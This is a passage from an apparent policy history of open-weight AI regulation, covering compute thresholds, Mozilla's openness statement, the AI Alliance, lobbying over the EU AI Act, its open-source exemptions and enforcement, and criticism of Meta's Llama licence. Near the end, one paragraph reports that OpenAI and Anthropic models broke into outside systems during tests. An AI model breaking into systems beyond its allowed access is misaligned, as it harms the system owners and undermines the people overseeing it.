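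The first models above the threshold appeared at about the time the order ended. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and outsiders estimate that its training took several times 10^26 operations. xAI did much of that training while the order was still in force. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, which followed in July. There is no complete public list of later models above the threshold, because the leading companies rarely publish parameter and token counts, and outsiders have to estimate computation from chips and training time. Given how fast training computation has grown, the best closed models of late 2026 are very probably above the threshold.

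It is harder to tell whether any open model has crossed the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, Meta would have passed 10^26 operations after training on about 20 trillion tokens, not much more than it used for Llama 3.1. But many large models, including DeepSeek's, use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only that share counts in the formula. If Muse Spark Open uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, Meta would have needed about 200 trillion tokens.

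## Mozilla's joint statement and the AI Alliance

Two days after Biden signed his order, the UK government opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that focused heavily on extreme dangers from the most advanced models. Mozilla chose that moment to publish a short statement in favour of openness, which more than 1,800 people eventually signed. About five weeks later, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and public bodies that planned to work on open AI together. Until then, most of the campaign's organisations had spoken only for themselves, though about a hundred people had signed Meta's statement in July.

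### What the signatories agreed on

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is fewer than 400 words long. The signatories wanted openness, transparency and broad access to be "a global priority", the phrase that Altman, Hassabis and others had used in May about reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The repetition was probably deliberate, because the signatories presented openness as a way to make AI safe.

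The signatories admitted that "openly available models come with risks and vulnerabilities", since criminals can abuse them and developers without the right skills can deploy them badly. But they thought that proprietary technology had the same problems and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They treated access and scrutiny as one thing, although supporters of licensing worried most about access to the weights, which nobody can recall after release.

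The signatories also called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst." Hardly anyone had argued for that idea. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, had called open release an important public good and wanted to restrict only the most dangerous models.

The statement aims to speed up independent research into what AI can do and the harm it can cause, increase public scrutiny, and make it easier for new developers of responsible AI to enter the market. Part of the second aim is to help regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems". This is a little surprising in a campaign document, because regulators need information from developers to monitor large systems, and a reporting requirement is one way to get it.

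The joint statement does not mention licensing, compute thresholds, Biden's order, the summit or any bill. The signatories warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power, but did not say which kind was wrong. They acknowledged a debate about the meaning of "open" without taking a side. They also said they had different views on how open-source AI "should be managed and released", which was most of what governments had to decide, including whether a developer could publish a powerful model's weights and who would have to approve it first.

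### Who signed

Mozilla counts 1,821 signatures and displays the first 82 with the signatories' names and, in most cases, affiliations. They were a much more mixed group than the people who had signed for Meta in July:

| Group | Examples | Why open models might appeal to them |
|---|---|---|
| Company scientists | Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta | They could publish their work, and outsiders would improve it |
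| Startups and investors | Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz | They could compete without permission from OpenAI or Google |
| Critics of large technology firms | Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane, Joy Buolamwini, Amba Kak | Outsiders could audit what companies build |
| Security experts | Bruce Schneier | More people could look for flaws |
| Open research groups | Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Jenia Jitsev of LAION | They could study models and data, and publish their own |
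| Rights and open-software groups | Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative | People could use and change software freely |
| Serving ministers | Jean-Noël Barrot of France, Audrey Tang of Taiwan | Their countries would depend less on a few American companies |

Eight of the 82 had a Mozilla affiliation. Nobody gave OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic as an employer.

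The critics were probably the most valuable signatories. They had no product to sell, so a legislator who dismissed Meta's July statement as lobbying could not dismiss them as easily. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that facial-analysis products from IBM and Microsoft misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Raji later worked with Buolamwini on a second audit. Kak helped run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies.

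Birhane signed the joint statement alongside two people from LAION, whose image data she had audited and criticised. She could audit the data because LAION had made it public, so both had a reason to defend openness even though they disagreed about the data.

The ministers' signatures did not commit their governments to anything, because the statement contains no policy to carry out. Barrot's signature was more significant because France was then negotiating the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, his predecessor as digital minister, also signed on behalf of Mistral.

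### What the breadth cost

LeCun worked for Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world, and Kak wanted such companies to have less power. Both could sign the statement because they opposed control of AI by a few companies, even if they had different companies in mind. LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulators, and a critic of the industry could have the same concern about Meta and still agree with every sentence of the statement.

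The word "open" also helped because it could mean several things. For Meta, openness mainly meant publishing weights, while an auditor might also want the training data. The statement endorses "a spectrum of approaches" from open source to open science, which covers both meanings.

Mozilla's statement was so vague that signatories could support or oppose Biden's order without contradicting the statement, and within days they were doing both. The order would have helped the government monitor large AI systems by requiring developers to report on them. Arvind Narayanan, who signed the statement, thought the order was good news on balance. Mensch also signed the statement, and in the same week he signed the investors' letter to Biden attacking the order.

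Even a supporter of licensing could have signed the statement, since someone who wanted licences for only the two or three most capable models could still favour open research, public scrutiny and new competitors. An official who read it would have learned that many respected people supported openness, but not whether they would oppose any particular rule.

### Mozilla's own account

Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), which Mark Surman and a co-author published on 7 November, is much more specific. They wrote that more than 1,500 other people had already signed the joint statement, so more than four-fifths of the final total signed in about the first week. The "third way" was between unbridled optimism and existential fear, which they thought had dominated coverage of the summit and the order.

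They proposed to combine well-designed regulation, competitive markets and open source. Unlike the joint statement, they criticised licensing by name. They were unhappy that people at the summit had hinted at licences for large language models, and quoted Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that licensing would increase concentration. They were also unhappy with the summit's focus on self-regulation by AI companies, which they did not consider real governance. They welcomed Biden's order, particularly its consultation on open weights.

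On competition, they wanted governments to enforce existing law and to intervene before dominant companies could buy or shut down their rivals. Their example was a British bill that would let a regulator set special rules for the most powerful technology firms. They pointed out that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google had bought DeepMind years before. Enforcement and early intervention are a better answer to concentrated power than open weights alone, because a startup with a free model may still depend on one of those companies for computing or money.

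In their account, the signatories treated openness as "neither a silver bullet nor a danger". The statement itself was bolder and ended by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". Their account also includes the concession that open source can be "twisted to further consolidate power" if it is done badly. The joint statement has no similar concession, which would have been awkward for Meta's scientists to sign.

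"The letter was just that — a letter," they wrote, adding that they hoped it was part of something bigger. Mozilla pursued more concrete goals separately. In his statement to the Senate the next day, Surman said Mozilla had joined nine other foundations and Vice President Kamala Harris in announcing $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a more specific joint letter. According to Mozilla (2024), it urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models.

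### The launch of the AI Alliance

Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance on 5 December, the day before the Senate forum on catastrophic risk and the start of what were supposed to be the final talks on the EU's AI Act. According to Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, complained that discussion of AI that year had focused on "a very small number of institutions", which he did not name when asked.

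The AI Alliance listed 57 founding members and collaborators. Eighteen were universities, including Yale, Imperial College London, the University of Tokyo and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The companies included AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face, Stability AI and Together. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat were listed separately. The list also included Jeremy Howard's fast.ai, the physics laboratory CERN and two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

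An analyst noted in Constellation Research's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance* (2023) that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia were missing from the Alliance. Although Nvidia executives had signed Meta's July statement, the company may not have wanted to help its competitors by joining. The Alliance planned to promote software that makes it easier to use a variety of AI chips, and its members included three rival chipmakers, AMD, Intel and Cerebras.

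Mistral, EleutherAI and Mozilla were not members either, although Mistral and EleutherAI had published well-known open models. *Champion for Openness*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that some of the missing developers used more permissive licences than Meta did.

The members planned to build tests and a catalogue of safety tools, develop open models in many languages, train people in AI skills and support academic research. They also planned to inform policymakers about the benefits and risks of AI and about "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI. Christina Montgomery had recommended this approach to the Senate in May. It was a clearer policy than anything in Mozilla's statement, but the long announcement mentioned it only in those two words. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the Alliance's work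 would help "whether models are shared openly or not".

The founders announced the Alliance before deciding how to run it. They promised working groups, a governing board and a technical committee, and Gil told Weiss that an outside non-profit might eventually take charge. Members would start projects and manage them independently, and other members could choose to join. This made it easy for 57 very different organisations to sign up, since none of them had to support a common position, but it also made it hard for the Alliance to act as one body in that winter's policy disputes.

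### Doubts about the Alliance

Critics immediately asked what the Alliance meant by "open". In an interview for *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023), Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, said he did not want to claim that the Alliance had a view yet. He wanted a working group to define several levels of openness. Lazzaro noted that researchers had already accused Meta of falsely calling Llama 2 open source, and thought Meta might be trying to change the standard instead of meeting it. She also asked whether the Alliance might benefit established companies, though she thought its university and non-profit members provided some balance.

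Her concern was reasonable. Separating fully open releases from weights-only ones would help buyers and regulators, but a company that had trouble meeting the strict definition was helping to write the looser ones. Leaving the term undefined was hardly better, because a university that joined could not know what kind of openness it was supporting.

Constellation Research analyst Andy Thurai could not see what the Alliance was offering. He listed existing tools for measuring a model's performance and fairness, including two from founding members: the MLPerf benchmark, which MLCommons runs, and AI Fairness 360, which IBM created. Thurai was right that the Alliance had announced little new, although a catalogue of tested tools could still help a small developer who doesn't know which ones to trust.

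Raghavan said the members had "double-digit billion dollars" of research and development capacity between them. That was what they spent on their own research, most of which would have happened without the Alliance.

### What the Alliance has done since

Much of the AI Alliance's early output was practical and did not address whether governments should restrict open weights. In mid-2024 its members published an introduction to AI safety tools and a guide to building systems that answer questions in specialised fields, according to the Alliance's *Blogs*. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics, a member, announced an affiliated prize for using AI in science.

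The Alliance had no formal structure until June 2025, a year and a half after its launch. By then it had more than 180 members. It set up two non-profit bodies (AI Alliance, 2025), a research and education laboratory organised as a charity and an association for industry standards and advocacy organised under the tax rules for trade associations. US law limits how much a charity can lobby, but a trade association can make lobbying its main activity. IBM and Meta were to provide the co-chairs of both boards.

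The AI Alliance's biggest project, Project Tapestry, began in April 2026. Members plan to use it to train large open models jointly without sending their data to one another. Each site trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. The project combines these into a new shared model and returns it to the sites for more training. A government or hospital that cannot legally export its records could therefore contribute to a model and then adapt it for its own use. LeCun, who had left Meta and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, became the Alliance's chief science adviser.

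By 1 September, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models this way, according to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*. The Alliance called it "a first result, not a finished answer". Its members had set a much higher standard at a planning meeting in Paris in May. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* says there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", meaning that a country cannot be independent in AI if its models are far behind the best. Tapestry is still very far from meeting that standard, because training over the internet remains far from frontier scale.

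The Alliance has continued to grow. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance* reported that in mid-2026 it had 205 organisations in 29 countries and more than 30 open projects. But the two founding companies have become much less prominent in its leadership. In August 2026, the Alliance's *Leadership* page listed IBM's Anthony Annunziata as chairman and nobody from Meta. By late November, the Alliance no longer listed Annunziata. The charity's five board members were then LeCun, two startup chief executives and representatives of two non-profits, MLCommons and Common Crawl. An IBM employee still leads the Alliance's work in Europe.

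Meta's absence from the board fits its recent decision to keep its best models closed, though the company has not abandoned open weights. The change may help the Alliance, because the group is harder to dismiss as a vehicle for Meta and IBM than it was in 2023. But the Alliance may also find it harder to raise the money needed to train large models.

### A letter and an organisation compared

Mozilla's statement was quick and easy to organise. It required a text that people could accept and a newsworthy day to publish it. Within a week, the organisers could show ministers, journalists and more than a thousand others that support for openness extended well beyond Meta. But signing did not oblige anyone to do more, and signatories with specific requests, like Surman and Ng, had to take them to Congress themselves.

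Unlike a letter, the Alliance could maintain software, train people and run experiments for years. It also had connections inside government. When the Alliance launched, the director of the National Science Foundation said the agency would offer its tools to researchers through the National AI Research Resource pilot. But the Alliance's membership made it a poor lobby in 2023. Federal agencies could hardly campaign against a bill in Congress, and a university that joined for the research might not have wanted to fight over licensing.

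When the dispute over open weights returned in July 2026, the companies again published a letter. Jensen Huang's letter had 25 signatories at release, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). IBM also signed (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at first, but OpenAI added its name later (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

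Huang's letter had far fewer and far less varied signatories than Mozilla's, but it warned lawmakers specifically against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Neither Nvidia nor Microsoft had joined the AI Alliance in 2023. Five days after the letter, the Alliance held a webinar about its future, where it presented its trade association as a way to bring experts together for policy and advocacy.

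## How open-source groups lobbied on the EU AI Act

Open-source groups in Brussels were lobbying on a written bill, while opponents of licensing in the United States were mostly arguing against outlines and speeches. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each wrote their own version, and negotiators from the three bodies then had to agree on a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The groups could therefore ask for changes to particular articles, and anyone can compare their requests with the final law.

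### How the bill reached foundation models

The Commission's draft regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, set strict rules for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and required transparency for some others. Someone who published a model had no duties unless the model became part of a high-risk system.

In December 2022 the Council extended many of the high-risk rules to "general purpose AI systems", including those released as open-source software. Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models a political subject. Its new Article 28b put duties on anyone who supplied a foundation model, including under an open-source licence. They would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check the training data, measure energy use, run a quality management system, register the model, and write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. Developers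 of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

The same version contained an exemption for open-source components. Three recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) said that the Act would not apply to components supplied non-commercially, that sharing a component on a public repository did not count as putting it on the market, and that its developer did not have to help companies that built it into a product. But when Parliament made the exemption binding in Article 2(5e), it excluded foundation models, so a volunteer who published a language model would still have had to comply with all of Article 28b.

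### The July position paper

On 26 July, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future responded with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Creative Commons writes free copyright licences, LAION is a German group that publishes image data, and Open Future is a European think tank that works on shared digital resources. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which had endorsed AI licensing in May.

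The open-source groups made five requests. The law should define "AI component", a term Parliament had used without explaining it. It should say clearly that developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories creates no duties. The new AI Office that Parliament wanted should work with the open-source community. Researchers should be allowed some testing in real-world conditions, because Parliament's research exemption excluded such testing, which seemed to include even an online demo. Finally, the duties for foundation models should be in proportion to a model's use and its developer's position.

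With the last request, the groups raised four practical objections to Article 28b. They thought the quality management system would be the biggest obstacle. This means written procedures, and people responsible for them, to make sure a product meets set standards. A volunteer project often has no final product in mind and cannot pay staff who know both the law and the technology.

They also worried that officials might read a phrase about involving independent experts in risk assessment as a requirement to hire outside auditors. They argued that experts could already examine open models more easily than closed ones. That is true, but it does not mean that anyone competent has examined a particular open model.

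The third objection was that groups like theirs usually trained on computers they didn't own, so only the owners could measure the electricity used. EleutherAI added that its cloud providers treated some of the required figures as proprietary. The complaint seems fair, though lawmakers could also have addressed it by requiring data centres to share the figures.

Finally, they asked who would keep the records for ten years. EleutherAI had spent almost three years as a volunteer group without a legal entity, and such a project can dissolve within months. A site such as Hugging Face could store the documents but could not answer a regulator's questions about them.

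### What the groups were willing to accept

The groups wanted every foundation model on the market or in service, including open ones, to meet baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. They did not ask lawmakers to exempt open models. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement accompanying the paper of the same title, said it "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption". The baseline also included the paragraph on independent experts, so the groups evidently wanted lawmakers to clarify that paragraph rather than delete it.

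The other duties in Article 28b, including quality management and energy measurement, would apply to models that a developer supplied commercially and to models in service that exceeded a threshold. The AI Office would set the threshold from current research and review it regularly. The groups did not suggest a number or say whether it should measure computation, users or something else. But they did not object to thresholds as such, and they were asking for binding rules. Three months later, American investors attacked Biden's order, though it required much less.

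Under EU law, a company can supply something commercially without charging for it. Meta had released Llama 2 for free as part of its business eight days before the paper came out, so the groups' plan would probably have imposed the full list of duties on Meta and exempted EleutherAI from most of them. The release also exposed a weakness in the groups' argument, which described open foundation models as research artefacts that people would adapt before using. That description fit the groups' own models well, but Llama 2 included versions ready for conversation.

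The second and fifth requests are also hard to reconcile. If posting a model in a public repository does not count as putting it on the market, a group that only uploads weights might also escape the baseline duties. The paper did not resolve this problem, which matters because a criminal can use the weights whether or not the developer had a commercial purpose.

### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

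By late October the negotiators were converging on tiered rules, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. This resembled the groups' proposal, but the negotiators had another precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which already placed extra duties on the very largest online platforms.

France, Germany and Italy then opposed the tiers. At a meeting on 10 November, their representatives objected to binding rules for foundation models of any size, and Parliament's officials walked out early. Nine days later, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described a joint paper in which the three governments asked for codes of conduct with no penalties at first.

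Under the plan from France, Germany and Italy, a developer would publish a technical data sheet on its model, with information on its intended uses and the results of any bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would write guidelines. The governments argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", as TechInformed quoted them, so the law should regulate applications. Clément Delangue had given the US House similar advice in June. Mark Surman of Mozilla had answered that argument in his statement to the Senate on 8 November, saying that some faults come from a model's original training.

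The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* noted that the codes would cover small providers as well as large ones. According to Reuters, the governments feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if the rules applied only to big American ones. The open-source groups had asked for nearly the opposite of the governments' uniform self-regulation. They wanted binding rules that varied with a developer's position.

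### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O

Two young companies had a lot to gain from the governments' position. Mistral, based in Paris, had raised €105 million in June, a few weeks after its founding, and published its first model in September under a standard open-source licence. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, sold access to its language models but kept their weights private, so its objection to the rules had little to do with openness.

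Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued on social media in November that the Act should go back to being a product-safety law. He compared a foundation model to a programming language such as C, which governments do not ban even though they ban malware written in it. He thought companies selling AI products would demand reliable models from their suppliers, so rules for products would improve models indirectly. This approach may work for a bank that buys from Mistral, but it does nothing about someone who downloads the weights to commit fraud, since that person is not selling a product and will not demand safeguards.

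Mistral was also advised by Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and owned shares in the company. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In September the French government put him and Mensch on a committee to advise it on generative AI. Critics saw a conflict of interest. By November France was asking for much the same thing as Mistral, though the public record doesn't show that O drafted any part of the French position.

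German Economy Minister Robert Habeck appeared at Aleph Alpha's event in early November, where the company announced about $500 million in funding and research money. He also said Europe should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Companies like Aleph Alpha may not have needed to lobby very hard, because they were among the few in Europe that could train a large language model and ministers had reasons of their own to protect them.

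Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the bill, was one of the sharpest critics of the lobbying. He told the newspaper La Tribune that Mistral was defending its business and not the public interest. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be seen as a historic failure. The Future Society wanted stricter duties for models trained with at least 10^24 operations. Supporters of regulating foundation models argued that if their developers had no duties, the work of making AI safe would fall on the smaller companies that built products on those models.

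Parliament refused to accept codes without binding rules to back them. Negotiators settled most of the rules on models during an all-night session on 6 and 7 December and agreed on the whole Act late on 8 December. That day, Mistral published its next open model, Mixtral, by posting a link to a torrent. President Emmanuel Macron complained the following week that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented, and France withheld its final approval until February 2024.

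Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, and released its most capable model without publishing the weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament who had worked on the Act, said the argument about protecting European companies seemed to have been a front for American big-tech lobbying. She was probably being unfair about Mistral's motives, since the investment was small and the company went on publishing other models. But lawmakers who had softened the rules to protect an independent European developer of open models had some reason to feel misled.

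### What the final Act requires

The final law speaks of "general-purpose AI models" and sorts them by risk. A model presents a "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The articles in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked with its later changes, divide the main duties as follows:

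| Model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Closed, without systemic risk | Document the model for the authorities; give information to companies that build on it; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere |
| Open-source, without systemic risk | Adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
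| Open or closed, with systemic risk | Do everything in the first row; test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against cyberattacks |

A developer does not need permission to train or release any of these models, so the Act is not a licensing system. If a model reaches the compute threshold, or its developer learns that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can also place a smaller model in the systemic-risk group.

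Open models lose their exemption when they are classified as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, a model's transparency and open-source licence are not sufficient reason to excuse its developer from the duties that follow. Some of these duties are poorly suited to models with published weights. Companies secure closed models mainly to prevent theft of the weights. That protection is pointless once the weights are public, though a break-in before release could still do harm.

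Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed 10^25 operations in July 2024, a month after lawmakers signed the Act, so the exemption almost immediately stopped covering the best open models.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) counts four open-source exemptions in the Act. Two are the exemptions for models in the second row of the table above, one from documentation and one from appointing a representative. The third covers complete open-source AI systems, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act bans, or have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The last covers people who supply open-source tools and other components to makers of high-risk systems. The groups' five requests fared unevenly:

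| Request of July 2023 | What the Act contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | A description in a recital, but no legal definition | Partly met |
| Create no duties for people who share open-source components | An exemption for tools and other components, but not for general-purpose models | Met except for the models themselves |
| Set up an AI Office that works with the open-source community | An AI Office within the Commission; academics and civil society may help with codes of practice | Largely met |
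| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | A broad research exemption that still leaves out real-world testing | Mostly refused |
| Adapt the duties for foundation models | Two levels of duty, with a 10^25 presumption that the Commission can change | Met, but with a different dividing line |

Recital 103 of the AI Act describes components as including software, data, models, tools and services. Recital 89 encourages developers of open components to publish model cards and data sheets, as many already did on Hugging Face. The refusal on testing is less damaging than it looks, because a research group can often put a demo online under the separate exemption for open-source systems. If the demo is a chatbot, the group must still tell users that they are talking to a machine.

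The final Act also removed most of the four practical problems. It does not require developers of general-purpose models to have a quality management system or hire outside auditors. Developers that have to document their energy use may estimate it from the computing they used. The ten-year rule remains, but it applies to the EU representatives of foreign developers, and developers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold do not need a representative.

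### Who can take credit

The July paper contributed little to the exemption for components, because Parliament had already adopted most of the exemption in June. The groups may have influenced Parliament earlier, since GitHub had been writing about the bill since at least February. After June, they mainly asked negotiators to keep the exemption. The research exemption resembles the Council's 2022 text, so it more likely came from the governments than from the groups.

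The groups most plausibly influenced the removal of the quality management duty and the change to the energy rule. The groups had explained in detail why these duties would not work for volunteers, and the final text avoids the problems they described. But France, Germany and Italy wanted to remove every binding duty on models, including these. The trilogues were closed, so outsiders cannot say whose argument persuaded the negotiators.

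The groups had not asked for the exemption from documentation. They had accepted technical documentation as a baseline duty for everyone, calling it necessary for any successful open-source project, and had wanted commercial suppliers to meet the full list of duties. Under the final Act, a company that publishes weights for business reasons has fewer duties than the groups had proposed, as long as its model stays below the systemic-risk threshold. This was a very good result for Mistral, whose models were all well below the threshold. The exemption fits better with lobbying by companies and governments than with the open-science groups' requests, though supporters of open source in Parliament might also have argued for it.

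The three governments did not get their main demand, because the duties are binding and the Commission can fine developers who break them. They did get codes of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. These codes are much stronger than the ones the governments had proposed, since a developer that doesn't follow them must show some other way that it complies.

By the autumn, the groups, the Spanish officials who led the Council's negotiators, Parliament and The Future Society had all supported some form of tiers, so the two-level structure cannot be credited to one side. But the groups had wanted the AI Office to choose the threshold after research, and lawmakers instead wrote 10^25 into the Act. That threshold depended only on computation, not on commercial use.

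### What counts as open source

In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained how officials would apply these rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show when developers can expect officials to act against them.

The Commission's guidelines usually count a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations. The Commission raised this threshold from an earlier draft because the smaller models it had examined were trained by academics and non-profits purely for research. By the usual estimate, EleutherAI's largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10^22 operations, so EleutherAI would have no general-purpose model duties for it. BLOOM, BigScience's multilingual model, took about 4 × 10^23 and would be covered.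 The threshold helps small research groups more than the open-source exemption does, because it also removes the copyright and training-data duties.

Contrary to the groups' second request, the guidelines treat uploading a general-purpose model above the floor to a public repository as placing it on the market. The person or group that uploads the model is responsible, not the site that hosts it, which was good news for Hugging Face and GitHub. When many people build a model together, the coordinator will usually be responsible, though officials decide case by case. Volunteer projects therefore still face much of the uncertainty they had in 2023 about who is responsible, but with fewer potential duties.

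To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, bans redistribution, requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses, or restricts companies with more than a set number of users. The developer may forbid particular uses that endanger public safety or fundamental rights, provided the limits are proportionate. It may also check users' identities, but may not refuse access because of a user's country.

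The rules on money are nearly as strict. A developer can sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model, but loses the exemption if people have to buy support to get the model or can only use it on a website with advertisements. A developer also generally loses the exemption by collecting users' personal data, unless it needs the data for security and makes no money from it.

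Meta's newest open model, Muse Spark Open, would probably fail this test because its licence has a revenue limit. Its training very likely used more than 10^25 operations, in which case a freer licence would not help. The guidelines do not require developers to publish their training data. The French consultancy inno3 argues in *Open Source and AI* that such a minimal definition encourages companies to call restricted models open.

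People who fine-tune an open model become responsible for the new version only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and then their duties cover only what they changed. If they do not know the original figure, they can substitute a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. Very few fine-tuners use close to either amount.

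Under the Act's rules for counting compute, developers must include the computing they use to generate private training data, even if they discard most of the data. But if they train a small model on a larger one's answers, they don't have to include the computing that trained the larger one, so a capable model can stay below the compute threshold. DeepSeek's R1 was well below it and had a very permissive licence, so its developer is exempt even from documenting it unless the Commission places it in the systemic-risk group.

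### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Mistral, which had lobbied against binding rules less than two years earlier, signed it.

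Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments postponed important duties for high-risk AI systems, eased requirements for some businesses and banned more practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They did not change the open-source exemption for models or the compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, although far more models now exceed that threshold than in 2023.

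Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to recall a model. Recalling an open model could remove the official copy and make it harder for European companies to use the model lawfully, but other copies would remain.

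Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. A unit of that size can examine only a few models closely, and it will probably start with the largest companies. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

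The Act's first serious test will not be about open models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private.

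Whether the Act covers the companies' internal tests may depend on the research exemption that the open-source groups tried to widen. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption covered these tests. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test met that description once the model entered another company's servers. The companies could reply that "real-world conditions" means a planned trial with real users, not an accident in a laboratory. If the groups had got the looser wording they asked for in 2023, the Commission's case might now be harder to make.

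Foreign developers of open models are likely to be the harder problem. The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. But those who qualify for the open-source exemption don't need a representative in the EU, so officials may have nobody in Europe to contact about a missing copyright policy. A Chinese developer whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold does need one, but if it has no European office or revenue and ignores the Commission, a fine will be hard to collect, and its weights will still be available on servers outside the EU.

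## The charge that corporate openness was open-washing

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can have fewer duties if its model counts as open source, so companies have a reason to use the term loosely. Critics call it open-washing when a company describes a product as open but withholds what openness is supposed to give people. In 2023 they aimed the charge mainly at Meta. Many of them disliked concentrated power as much as Jeremy Howard did but doubted that Meta's way of releasing models would reduce it.

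### What the Llama 2 licence allowed

Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, people could copy, change and redistribute the model, sell products built on it, and own the changes they made. But Meta added conditions that an open-source software licence cannot include.

A company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needed separate permission from Meta, which could refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) described this as a move to lock out rivals and mentioned TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The clause applied only to user numbers from June 2023, so a startup that later grew past 700 million would not have needed permission. OpenUK (2023), a British body that promotes open technology and backed the release, seems to have misread the clause as a cap on any product that reached that size.

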